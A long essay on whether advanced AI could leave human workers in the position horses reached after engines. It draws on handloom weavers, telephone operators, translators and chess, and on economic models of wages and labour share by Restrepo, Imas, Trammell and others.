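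Farm horses had to earn more than they cost, but owners now keep most horses at a loss. In the Maryland survey, owners who belonged to a horse association spent an average of $40,456 on each Thoroughbred racehorse in 2022 and $19,110 on each recreational horse. Owners outside the associations spent about $3,150 on each recreational horse. A third of the owners in the association survey had household incomes of at least $150,000. Freakonomics Radio mentions a $5 million offer for one showjumper, but an ordinary riding horse sells for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

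This reduced role may be less stable than it looks. The horse population recovered strongly after 1960. A Department of Agriculture survey found 5.3 million horses and other equines in 1999, nearly all of them kept for recreation. USEF's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever* gave a figure of 9.2 million horses for 2005, and *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) gave about ten million. The American Horse Council's estimate was down to 7.2 million in its 2017 report, according to EquiManagement's *Horse Industry Statistics Veterinarians Should Know*, and it fell again in 2023.

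Different methods may explain some of these changes, but breeding has also declined. Eleven leading breed groups registered 277,000 horses in 2001, 105,000 in 2019 and 124,000 in 2022. Horses commonly live for 25 years or more, so the population may still be adjusting to the drop. The next national study is due in 2028, according to Northwest Horse Source's *American Horse Council Foundation Begins Work on 2028 National Economic Impact Study*. Horses are in no danger of dying out, but their numbers have fallen for two decades, so the size of their new role is not yet settled.

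### Are people different from horses?

Albrecht, an economist, thinks the comparison fails because people can move to whatever customers want next. When a machine makes something cheaper, buyers have money left over to spend on other things. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on physical goods. As factories made goods cheaper, spending shifted towards services such as health care, education and restaurants, which now account for about two-thirds of it. Services also pay a larger share of their income to workers. He says horses had no similar kind of work to move into.

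But horses did have one for most of the nineteenth century. Cheap rail freight created more deliveries, and those needed horses. The process Albrecht relies on kept horses in work until engines could do the new jobs too. His evidence shows that people have benefited from the same process for much longer and across far more kinds of work, but it can't show that machines will never be able to do the new work people move into.

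Albrecht also sets a very demanding test for a collapse. He says human labour would go the way of the horse only if no dollar spent anywhere paid for any human work, including making the materials or driving the lorry. By that standard, horse labour hasn't collapsed either, since half a million horses are still working. Most people would be alarmed well before human work reached zero, and in one extreme case the minimum share of spending he calculates for it is 4.5%.

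Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He defines a perfect substitute as one that replaces the same number of workers at every task. To be a perfect substitute for people, an AI system that could do the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. He thinks engines came close to being perfect substitutes because they were about a hundred times better than horses at everything.

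Farmers found the early tractor very good at ploughing but useless for weeding between rows, and engineers spent decades closing the gaps. But even an imperfect substitute can displace a worker. In the example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling, and the horse still loses its place. Tabarrok partly accepts this, saying that people's wages could fall if AI made the things they produce cheap enough.

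His second argument is stronger. People can use new technology to produce more, which is why farmers can still make a living when food is cheap, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. Horses did gain from canals and better breeding, but only in ways that people arranged for them, and they could never operate the machine that replaced them. This difference protects people for as long as the machines work better with a person in charge. Tabarrok says he would worry if robots caught up with people at physical work while AI's intelligence stagnated, because AI would then be a much closer substitute for people without producing much growth. (Like Brynjolfsson and McAfee, he also points out that people can own the machines.)

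DeLong, an economic historian, considers Lowrey's question of whether a worker today is more like a horse or like coal. Better steam engines needed less coal for each job, but they made steam power so much cheaper that people used it for many more things and burned more coal overall. He expects demand for software engineers and others who can use AI in their work to rise for a while, as demand for coal did. Over a longer period, he thinks workers could lose any particular set of tasks to machines, as horses did.

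The horse's history fits his view, because better engines first increased the demand for horses and later destroyed it. The change was hard to see in the number of horses, which was still close to its peak in 1920, when prices were already falling and breeders were cutting back. In an occupation, the nearest equivalents to horse prices and breeding are pay and recruitment, and either could fall for years while most existing workers still had jobs.

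## What became of people whose trades were overtaken by machines?

Between 1801 and 1820, the number of handloom weavers in the British cotton industry rose by almost half, to 240,000, while a typical weaver's weekly pay fell by about two-thirds. As with horses, the price of the work gave a much better warning of decline than the number doing it.

### Handloom weavers

Earlier machines, for spinning, had made the hand-loom weavers prosperous. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and people could easily learn to use a hand loom and work it at home. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned 93% more than they would have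 if their pay had kept its old ratio to a building labourer's.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Weekly pay in Bolton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | |
| 1792 | 95,000 | almost none | |
| 1801 | 164,000 | almost none | 26s 8d |
| 1806 | 184,000 | almost none | 20s 0d |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 1% | 14s 7d |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% | 8s 9d |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% | 6s 4d |
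| 1845 | 60,000 | 95% | |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 97% | |
| 1860 | 10,000 | nearly 100% | |

The pay figures, in shillings and pence, come from a parliamentary inquiry of 1835 and are averages for periods of about seven years around or up to the year shown. A weaver's weekly pay bought 100 pounds of flour at the start of the century and 38 pounds by about 1830. In the good years many weavers had reportedly worked four days a week, but by the 1830s they were working six, often for 14 to 16 hours a day.

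Acemoglu and Johnson point out that unsympathetic witnesses gave much the same account as the weavers, who had a reason to exaggerate because they were asking Parliament for help. A separate national series also shows average pay falling from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830.

Hand-loom weavers' pay in Bolton had dropped by 45% by the 1810s, when power looms wove only a small share of the cloth, so the machines can't explain the whole fall. The trade was easy to enter and people kept joining it, which probably held pay down at first. Power looms then removed any chance of a recovery. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two of them could weave up to fifteen times as much as a man at a hand loom.

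Most of the weavers who stayed had nowhere else to go. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and the power looms were generally worked by women, at lower pay than the men had been used to. The historian David Landes thought the weavers valued their independence too much to accept factory discipline, which may be true of some. Factory jobs became plentiful later. By 1850 the cotton industry employed about 370,000 people, almost the same number as in 1820, but nearly nine in ten now worked in factories. The totals don't show how many of the missing weavers had moved into the mills and how many had died or grown too old to work.

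Allen argues that hand weavers' high pay helped bring about the power loom. William Horrocks's power loom of the early 1800s passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It was profitable only because hand-woven cloth was so expensive, at about 300 pence for a standard piece. If weavers had still earned what they did before the boom, relative to labourers, a piece would have cost about 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. Engineers didn't reach that speed until around 1820. Allen thinks the power loom might never have been invented without the boom, since nobody would have paid for the extra years of development. That seems too strong a conclusion from a cost model, but a delay of a decade or two is plausible.

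Low pay protected hand weavers in Ulster for a while. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Irish linen manufacturers still used hand weavers in the 1840s because a man would work for about a shilling a day. Then famine and emigration reduced the number of workers, wages rose, and manufacturers began to install power looms. This fits Leontief's view that accepting lower wages can only delay replacement.

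### Harris Tweed

A few people in Britain still weave by hand for a living. The best-known group works in the Outer Hebrides, off the west coast of Scotland. In the 1840s, as hand weaving of cotton was collapsing, a landowner's widow, Lady Dunmore, began promoting the islanders' woollen cloth to her wealthy friends. Under a 1993 Act of Parliament, cloth can be called Harris Tweed only if islanders have woven it by hand at home, from wool dyed and spun on the islands.

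Hand weavers still make Harris Tweed because the law protects the name and weaving is the one step buyers care about. A mainland mill can make a very similar tweed on power looms, but it can't sell it as Harris Tweed. The islanders' own mills use machines to spin the yarn and finish the cloth.

The trade has fewer than 200 weavers, or less than one for every thousand cotton weavers in 1820. Output has fallen by around nine-tenths since its peak of 7.6 million yards in 1966, so even this protected niche has not been very stable. It also did nothing for the weavers of Bolton, who lived elsewhere, worked with a different fibre and needed an income a century earlier.

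Far more people weave by hand in India, where the government's 2019–20 handloom census counted about 3.5 million workers, including those who prepare the yarn. About two-thirds of their households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then roughly $70. Some Indian weavers make luxury cloth, but many are more like the Ulster weavers than those in the Hebrides.

### Telephone operators

Hundreds of real telephone exchanges resembled Leontief's imaginary one, which gradually loses all its operators. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to American operators as AT&T replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches. In 1920, operators made up about 4% of young, white, American-born working women. Many left each year, so perhaps one in seven women born around 1900 held the job at some point.

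The switch to dial telephones is well suited to study because it was abrupt and came to different towns at different times. Engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment within a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 towns and small cities that switched before the 1940 census with more than 2,500 that did not. After a town switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50–80%.

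Feigenbaum and Gross then looked for the women who had already been operators. Women are usually very hard to trace from one census to the next, because most changed their surnames when they married. The researchers used family trees built by users of a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators, and compared each one with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

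Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities, a drop of about a third. Women over 25 fared worst and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those still working were typically in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of former operators in other cities. These figures include many women who would have left work to raise a family anyway, so the average loss among women who wanted to stay was larger.

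The next generation did much better. The researchers estimate that a switch changed the employment rate of women aged 16 to 25 by just 0.03 percentage points, even though it removed operating jobs equal to 0.66% of the group. But the usual margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so this estimate alone does not rule out that none of the lost jobs was replaced.

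The figures for particular occupations are more convincing. The share of young working women employed as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Lawyers and doctors may have wanted secretaries all along but been unable to compete with the telephone company for workers. The youngest women more often took jobs as waitresses, which paid less.

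The occupation took a long time to shrink because the telephone network was growing and operators still connected long-distance calls. Telephone companies had 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. But the workforce grew older because, as with horses, existing operators stayed on while fewer young ones joined. Young, white, American-born women made up 69% of operators in 1920 and only 28% in 1940.

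### How many occupations has automation eliminated?

The economist James Bessen looked at the roughly 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that most still existed in 2010. Some had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, and a few because a new technology made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only the disappearance of elevator operators mainly to automation.

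This is evidence against the idea that machines regularly wipe out whole occupations, but it shows very little about what happened to the people in them. An occupation counts as surviving whether it has lost 98% of its workers or doubled in size. Telephone operators count, for example, although only a few thousand are left in the United States. The distinction between automation and obsolescence also made little difference to telegraph operators, who were out of work either way.

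Bessen mainly wanted to explain why automating part of a job often doesn't reduce employment. The number of workers an industry needs is its output multiplied by the labour each unit takes. He found that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in America during the nineteenth century. Output therefore had to grow fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers in work. It grew by more than that, because people who had owned very few clothes bought many more once they were cheap.

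That growth can stop. Once people have all the cloth they want, a better loom means fewer weavers, and American textile employment eventually fell steeply. Growth in output also can't save jobs if each unit needs no labour. Elevator operators disappeared for that reason, even though people were riding in more elevators than ever.

### Chess after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today a free program on a phone can beat any player. For a while, a person and a computer working together could beat a computer playing alone, but that advantage had largely disappeared by the 2010s because the person had almost nothing left to add. Andy Jones used chess as a second example in his essay on horses.

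Yet chess is more popular than ever. Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are dormant or duplicates, but millions of people play every day. Computers have probably helped by letting beginners check their mistakes and spectators see who is winning.

Very few of these people make a living from playing. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, but prizes shrink quickly below the top few dozen players. Most other professionals, including many grandmasters, depend on teaching, writing or making videos. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who live entirely on prizes and appearance fees, but even 1,000, which is probably generous, would be one for every 200,000 accounts.

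Chess is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because chess players never lost their main role. People wanted to play each other or watch two humans compete, rather than obtain good moves, and a stronger machine doesn't provide that. Chess shows that people will go on valuing human performance for its own sake, and that this can give many people enjoyment while providing few with a living.

### Translators

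In most translation work, the customer wants a readable contract or instruction manual and doesn't much care who produced it. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets where use of Google Translate had grown at different rates. For each extra percentage point of growth in use, translator employment grew about 0.7 points more slowly. They estimate that the country would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023 without machine translation.

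Translation has not collapsed as an occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 75,000 jobs for translators and interpreters in 2024, with median pay of around $59,000, and it expected slight growth over the following decade. But this category includes interpreters, who work face to face in hospitals and courts, so the total may not show losses among people who translate documents. Most of Frey and Llanos-Paredes's data also predate chatbots, which handle tone and context much better than older software. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, more than a third of the translators who replied said they had already lost work to generative AI, and over 40% said it had reduced their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

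Translators can also keep their jobs but earn less. Agencies increasingly ask them to correct machine drafts at a lower rate per word. Suppose a translator used to produce 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word, and now corrects 5,000 words a day at 4 cents. Daily earnings fall from $250 to $200. Because each translator now handles twice as much text, the agency needs only half as many of them unless its customers order more text. An official count would still record the remaining translators as employed, just as a count of weavers did in 1820.

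Literary translation may be the nearest equivalent to Harris Tweed. Some readers and publishers care that a person chose the words, and will presumably keep paying for that. But the work was already badly paid, and many literary translators have relied on commercial work to pay the rent.

### Who found other work?

By the late eighteenth century, machines had destroyed hand spinning, but weaving seemed to absorb the people who lost their work, which gave economists of the time a reassuring example. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he publicly changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him. He also wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be no demand for labour.

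Some former spinners became weavers, but Allen argues that many women in farming villages lost their spinning income and found nothing to replace it. Weaving jobs grew mostly in Lancashire, and largely for men. The new jobs made up for the old ones in the national total, but they often went to different people in different counties.

The telephone operators' successors had two advantages over the weavers. Fewer of them needed other work at once, and offices, shops and restaurants wanted to hire people much like them. By the early nineteenth century, about one in ten British men wove cotton, far too many for other trades to take in quickly, whereas each switch to dial removed about 2% of young women's jobs in one town. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, where there was less other work to go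 to.

The operators may also have had better prospects than most women of their time. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940, and many offices discriminated in the same way, so the women in the study belonged to a group that employers favoured.

Translators have the skills for many other jobs, such as editing, copywriting, teaching languages and handling customers abroad. But AI is improving at most of these too, and Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that employers' demand for foreign-language skills also grew more slowly where people used machine translation more. By contrast, a young woman who could no longer become a telephone operator in 1930 could learn to type instead, because dial telephones did not automate typing.

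## Could people keep a small but paid place in an economy run by AI?

Advanced AI, unlike the dial telephone, would do nearly every kind of work, so people who lost one job to it couldn't count on finding another that it did badly. To stay in paid work, they would need some other advantage, such as costing less or being human.

AI can't yet do nearly all work, but it is improving quickly at work done on computers. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing a logo or modelling a house. Human evaluators count the AI's work as a success if it is at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.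 In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's model of that name had the best score, 41.3%, and the next best was 21.3%.

The 41% score doesn't apply to all remote work. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report, points out that the test leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and jobs that last for months. AI does best at sound, images, reports and gathering data, and worst when many files have to be consistent, as in a 3D model of a house. Still, these projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, and the best score was only 15.8% as recently as July.

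### Why pay could hold up while labour's share disappears

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing without limit. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts with a simple equation for each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the number of people doing it, and Q is the computing power, or compute, assigned to it. α is the compute needed to match one person. It may be enormous for a therapist, but Restrepo assumes it is always finite. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of Q.

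Restrepo then divides work into two types. Work is a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines keep doing more of it, or if its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising excessively. He suggests hospitality, crafts and literature as examples, and thinks academic economics may be one too.

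In the model, computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that only people delivered goods. As compute grew, factories would produce more, but the number of people making deliveries would stay the same. Each extra delivery would become more valuable until it was worth using compute for some of them. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because there is more delivering to do than people can manage. People can keep making deliveries alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may remain entirely theirs.

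Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + C₁H₁ + C₂H₂ + …) + S

Q is now all the compute in the economy, and A is the output that one more unit of compute would produce. H₁ is the number of people with a particular skill, and C₁ is the compute needed to replace one of them in the task where replacing them takes the most compute. S is the output of people whose skills are best suited to supplementary work that computers don't do. The equation counts each worker as a certain amount of extra compute.

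A worker with the first skill therefore earns A × C₁, the value of the compute that would replace them. An employer wouldn't pay more, because compute would be cheaper, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below this. People doing the supplementary work in S earn less than it would cost to replace them, or employers would automate that work too. The cost of using a tractor put a similar ceiling on the price of a horse's work.

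Suppose 100 people each do work that would take 10 units of compute, and a unit of compute produces $5,000 worth of goods a year. Each person then earns $50,000 a year. As the total amount of compute grows, their pay stays the same while their share of total income shrinks.

| Compute in the economy | Total income | Pay of all 100 people | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
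| 9,000 units | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| 99,000 units | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |

The labour share, the fraction of total income that goes to workers, approaches zero even though nobody has taken a pay cut. The rest goes to whoever owns the computers.

In the model, wages don't lose purchasing power as chips get cheaper, because they are tied to compute. Compute produces everything people buy, so once computers do all the bottleneck work, a unit of compute always buys the same amount of goods. Horses had no such protection, because the value of their work fell faster than the cost of their upkeep.

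Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Competition already puts every worker where they add most to output, so their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high as what they could make in the zone.

Individual workers can still take large pay cuts. If a shortage of compute delays automation, Restrepo expects people to move gradually from one task to another, with temporary falls in pay. If the delay comes from waiting for better software, a program could take over somebody's last unautomated task overnight. They would lose the premium for doing something no machine could do, and their pay would drop to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

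How soon labour's share would collapse depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers, as of about 2023, could perform 10²¹. By these figures, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to equal everyone's brains combined. But a pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less compute than a brain has, and replacing a worker may likewise take far less than simulating a whole brain, so labour's share could start to fall much sooner.

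### What if land or energy is scarce too?

Restrepo's argument about the AI-free zone assumes that its workers keep the land and energy they used before. He acknowledges that it fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for these resources. In *Discussion*, a published response to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say this matters a great deal. They point out that materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth no matter how much cognitive work computers do. They say Restrepo's results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers.

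A simple farming economy shows what could go wrong. Suppose 100 people work 100 acres, and the harvest is

food = (workers + machines)^0.6 × acres^0.4

Without machines, the workers grow 100 units of food. In a competitive market, they receive 60 units and the landowners receive 40. The economy then gains 900 machines, each as productive as one worker.

| | No machines | 900 machines |
|---|---|---|
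| Food grown | 100 | 398 |
| Wage of each worker | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Rent of each acre | 0.40 | 1.59 |
| All wages and rent together | 100 | 183 |

The harvest almost quadruples, but wages fall by 60%. If a person needs 0.3 units of food a year to live, workers can no longer live on their wages. They can't support themselves by farming without machines either, because renting the 100 acres would now cost 159 units and they would grow only 100.

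Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, as it does here, from 100 to 183. People own those resources just as they own their labour, he says, so AI can't make them collectively worse off. That is true of people as a whole, but it doesn't help a worker who owns no land, because the same development cuts the worker's wage and quadruples the rent.

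He also expects AI to increase the supply of land and energy. More energy seems likely, since machines can build power stations and solar panels. They can't make much more land, but they can reduce how much farming needs. So whether wages keep up with the cost of living depends on whether AI saves land faster than it creates new uses for it, and we can't tell from Restrepo's model which will happen.

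Thompson and colleagues have two further doubts about the benefits to workers. Restrepo compares a world with no automation to one with full automation, but today's workers would start from somewhere in between. They may already have gained from machines that help them, and could lose those gains when machines replace them. His model also assumes that workers receive the full value of what they add to output, but the owners of AI might become powerful enough to change the rules so that workers receive less.

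They also warn that full automation could take a long time. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They cite a study estimating that, in many jobs computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automating halved every year. But they were writing in October 2025, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. It has since risen to 41.3%, which suggests that automating work done entirely on a computer won't take decades, although automating physical work might.

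### Markets too small for the biggest AI firms

Restrepo's equation does not depend on whether people and AI work in large or small firms. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model the firms themselves in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, and find that human teams can sometimes survive in a small market after AI has taken over a large one.

Their main example has fourteen people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. The other two people, the coordinators, score 1 at both but help others work together. A firm needs both skills, so its weaker one holds it back. The model measures its competence as

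2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

using the team's average scores. A coder working alone gets 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. A good team can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person.

Anyone can run any number of copies of the AI for 1 each. People can earn 0.25 outside these firms, so they won't work for less. Any amount can be sold at a fixed price in a large market, while a second, small market is soon full. Before AI arrives, each coder or writer earns 4.15.

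An AI that roughly matches the average person leaves all fourteen in work, but the coders and writers earn only 2.90 because the AI can supply the same product. If the AI becomes better than everyone at both coding and writing, the coders and writers move from the large market to the small one, where they earn 0.39, less than a tenth of their original pay. The coordinators earn slightly more, 0.48, because the AI still needs help working in teams.

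The coordinators lose this advantage once AI is also better than everyone at teamwork. At a level of coordination the paper calls "supercooperative", a firm that doubles its number of AI copies more than doubles its output. One giant firm then takes over the large market, and the coordinators become unemployed. The small market can't buy enough for such a firm to benefit fully from its size, so human coders and writers keep their jobs there, alongside AI firms.

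Current AI seems to be well below that level. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that imply doubling the number of agents in a team raises output by only about 40–60%, though they add that these figures leave out the value of finishing sooner.

Customers in the small market don't care who made the product. People keep their jobs there partly because they will work for less than it costs to run a copy of the AI. Imas and colleagues remove this advantage by raising the lowest pay people will accept from 0.25 to 1, the cost of an AI copy. In that version, the AI scores only 4 at coding and writing, and the researchers gradually improve its coordination. Once AI-only firms become cheaper, all the human firms close and the number of employed coders and writers falls from twelve to zero.

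Like the cheese shop that sells the same cheddar as the supermarket, a human team in this position survives by being cheap, and only while its members can live on what they earn. Imas and colleagues also say that they haven't considered what happens to employment if AI keeps improving after it first surpasses everyone. Their result therefore shows that a reduced role is possible at one stage of AI's development, but not that it would last.

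### Goods people want because a person made them

People's jobs would be much safer if customers specifically wanted a human to do them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. They think the economy could grow without limit even if AI never replaced such work, so most of Restrepo's conclusions would still hold.

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas says he thinks this kind of work could be much more than a minor exception. He expects AI to make ordinary goods so cheap that people spend more of their money on services in which the person providing them matters. He calls this work the "relational sector" and includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality workers. Related sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

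This would continue the long shift in spending from goods to services, during which farming's share of American workers has fallen from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2%. Imas cites research by Diego Comin and two colleagues, who attribute more than 75% of such shifts to rising incomes rather than price changes. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

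Part of Imas's explanation is that people want things others can't have. In experiments with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't get it. The product was the same either way and the buyers were anonymous, so they couldn't have been showing off. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% if AI had been involved. People seemed to feel that anything AI had made could be made again.

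These experiments are good evidence that people value some things more when a human makes them, but weaker evidence about jobs. Prints can be exclusive only if the artist makes very few of them, and AI-made prints gained from exclusivity too. The experiments also tested objects, whereas most of the jobs Imas has in mind involve looking after people or teaching them.

Personal services could employ far more people than art does. One singer can entertain a whole stadium, but a tutor giving undivided attention can teach only one student at a time. If every adult bought twenty hours of such attention a week, there would be twenty hours of work a week for every adult. However, customers would need enough money to pay for those hours and would have to want to spend their time that way.

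### Will people go on choosing the human version?

The economist Philip Trammell agrees that even a mild preference for human work could, in principle, keep labour's share of income high. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, he explains how this could happen and why it probably won't.

He describes a person's satisfaction with an equation like this one:

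u = N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, and L is the amount of human work they enjoy. N is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give, while human work can add at most 1. If N is 10, people like machine-made goods far more than human work, but they eventually have so many that another one adds almost nothing.

Prices follow the value of one extra unit, so spending on machine-made goods is proportional to K × e^(−K/N), and spending on human work is proportional to L × e^(−L). The table keeps L at 1, because the number of people doesn't grow with the number of machines. The middle column assumes nobody invents new goods, so N stays at 10. In the last column, inventions make N grow as fast as K.

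| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share with no new goods | Labour share with constant invention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

People end up spending nearly all their money on each other if there are no new goods, but almost none if invention is constant. The number of people and how much they like human work are the same in both columns.

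Trammell expects something closer to the last column. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead, people invented new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector now makes up 1.1% of the American economy, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

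Brand loyalty has not protected older products from newer ones either. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of the American soda market in 1940 to less than a fifth today, as competitors kept inventing other drinks. This happened even though the company controls the drink's supply and many people still love it. Advanced AI could similarly draw demand away from human work, because it could design new things for people to want as well as make them.

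Human company also takes time. Forethought gives the example of a rich passenger who prefers driverless taxis and would turn down a ride with a driver even if it were free. If machines offered much better entertainment, people might not want to spend their time on a concert by human musicians, even a free one. Human-made furniture takes up room that something better could fill, and a human-cooked meal uses up appetite.

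The money that Imas expects people to spend on each other could instead go to other scarce things, such as beaches and minerals. It could also go to weapons, lawsuits or advertising, where each side wants to outdo the other, so having more doesn't satisfy anyone. And some people might never run out of uses for machines, for example if they wanted to live longer or create happy artificial minds.

In the comments on Imas's essay, Trammell objected that rich people have probably spent more than others on human performers since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, he argued, yet they still spend almost nothing on performers, so what the rich buy today may not predict what everyone will buy later. Imas replied that performers are a poor guide because care, education and hospitality make up most of the relational sector he has in mind. He added that today's rich choose human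 services even though they have mass-produced alternatives, which the medieval rich lacked. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee shops count as partly relational, the sector's share may have risen a great deal.

Imas and Trammell both think labour's share of income could fall, but Imas expects it to remain substantial, while Trammell expects it to approach zero. They make different assumptions about whether machines will keep offering new things that people prefer to human attention. Optimists assume that a fair part of spending will still go to people however good the alternatives become, while pessimists assume that it won't.

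The large number of paid teachers and nurses is weaker evidence than it seems that people would keep paid work in an economy run by AI, because customers have never been able to choose a machine that teaches or nurses equally well. Nobody knows how much of what customers spend is for the person rather than the lesson or treatment. Some buyers stayed with mechanical watches and vinyl records after better technology arrived, but most left. A better test will come when AI tutors are clearly as good as human ones and parents who can afford either choose between them.

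### How much would a small share pay?

Albrecht takes Trammell's argument seriously but doubts that people would stop paying for every kind of human service at once. To get his minimum labour share of 4.5%, he supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy, including law, medicine and most management. The other 15% of spending goes to things such as care for the elderly, teaching in person and live performance. If at least 30% of that money pays for human work, the labour share is at least

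0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two figures he chose. Trammell's argument is about whether people would shift that 15% of spending to new machine-made goods as well. If only 5% of spending stayed with human services, the labour share could be as low as 1.5%.

Albrecht also points out that workers' pay need not fall when their share of income does, because the economy may be growing. Workers in rich countries now receive roughly 60% of income. If their share fell to 4.5%, output would have to grow about 13-fold (0.60/0.045) to keep their total pay the same. If it fell to 1.5%, output would have to grow 40-fold.

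Thirteenfold growth would take about 131 years at 2% a year, which is normal for a rich country. It would take 27 years at 10% and 10 years at 30%. In the meantime, total pay would fall if labour's share shrank faster than output grew. If the share fell steadily to 4.5% over twenty years, the economy would have to grow by nearly 14% a year to keep total pay from falling. Such growth would be extraordinary by past standards, but an economy in which machines can build more machines might achieve it.

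If the economy didn't grow, 4.5% of income would pay today's average wage to about one worker in thirteen. Even with enough growth to keep total pay constant, that pay might go to very different people. Trammell points out that a few top entertainers could earn most of the pay that remained, and everyone else's wages would then still shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy. Care work would spread the money more widely, because a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time.

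## Would advanced AI leave people the means to live?

Many people already live without wages. Children depend on their parents, pensioners on savings and the state, and landlords on rent. If advanced AI left most people with little or no pay, they would have to live in similar ways. AI systems might still need people for something, people might own enough to live on, or whoever controlled the machines might support them for nothing in return.

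### When would it pay AI to help people?

Lo and Zhao test Butler's idea of kindly machines with a model that divides AI into lineages, such as all the copies of one family of AI models. Each cycle of training and use lasts between three months and a year. In each cycle, a copy either serves people, which takes a fraction c of its resources, or uses all its resources to make more copies.

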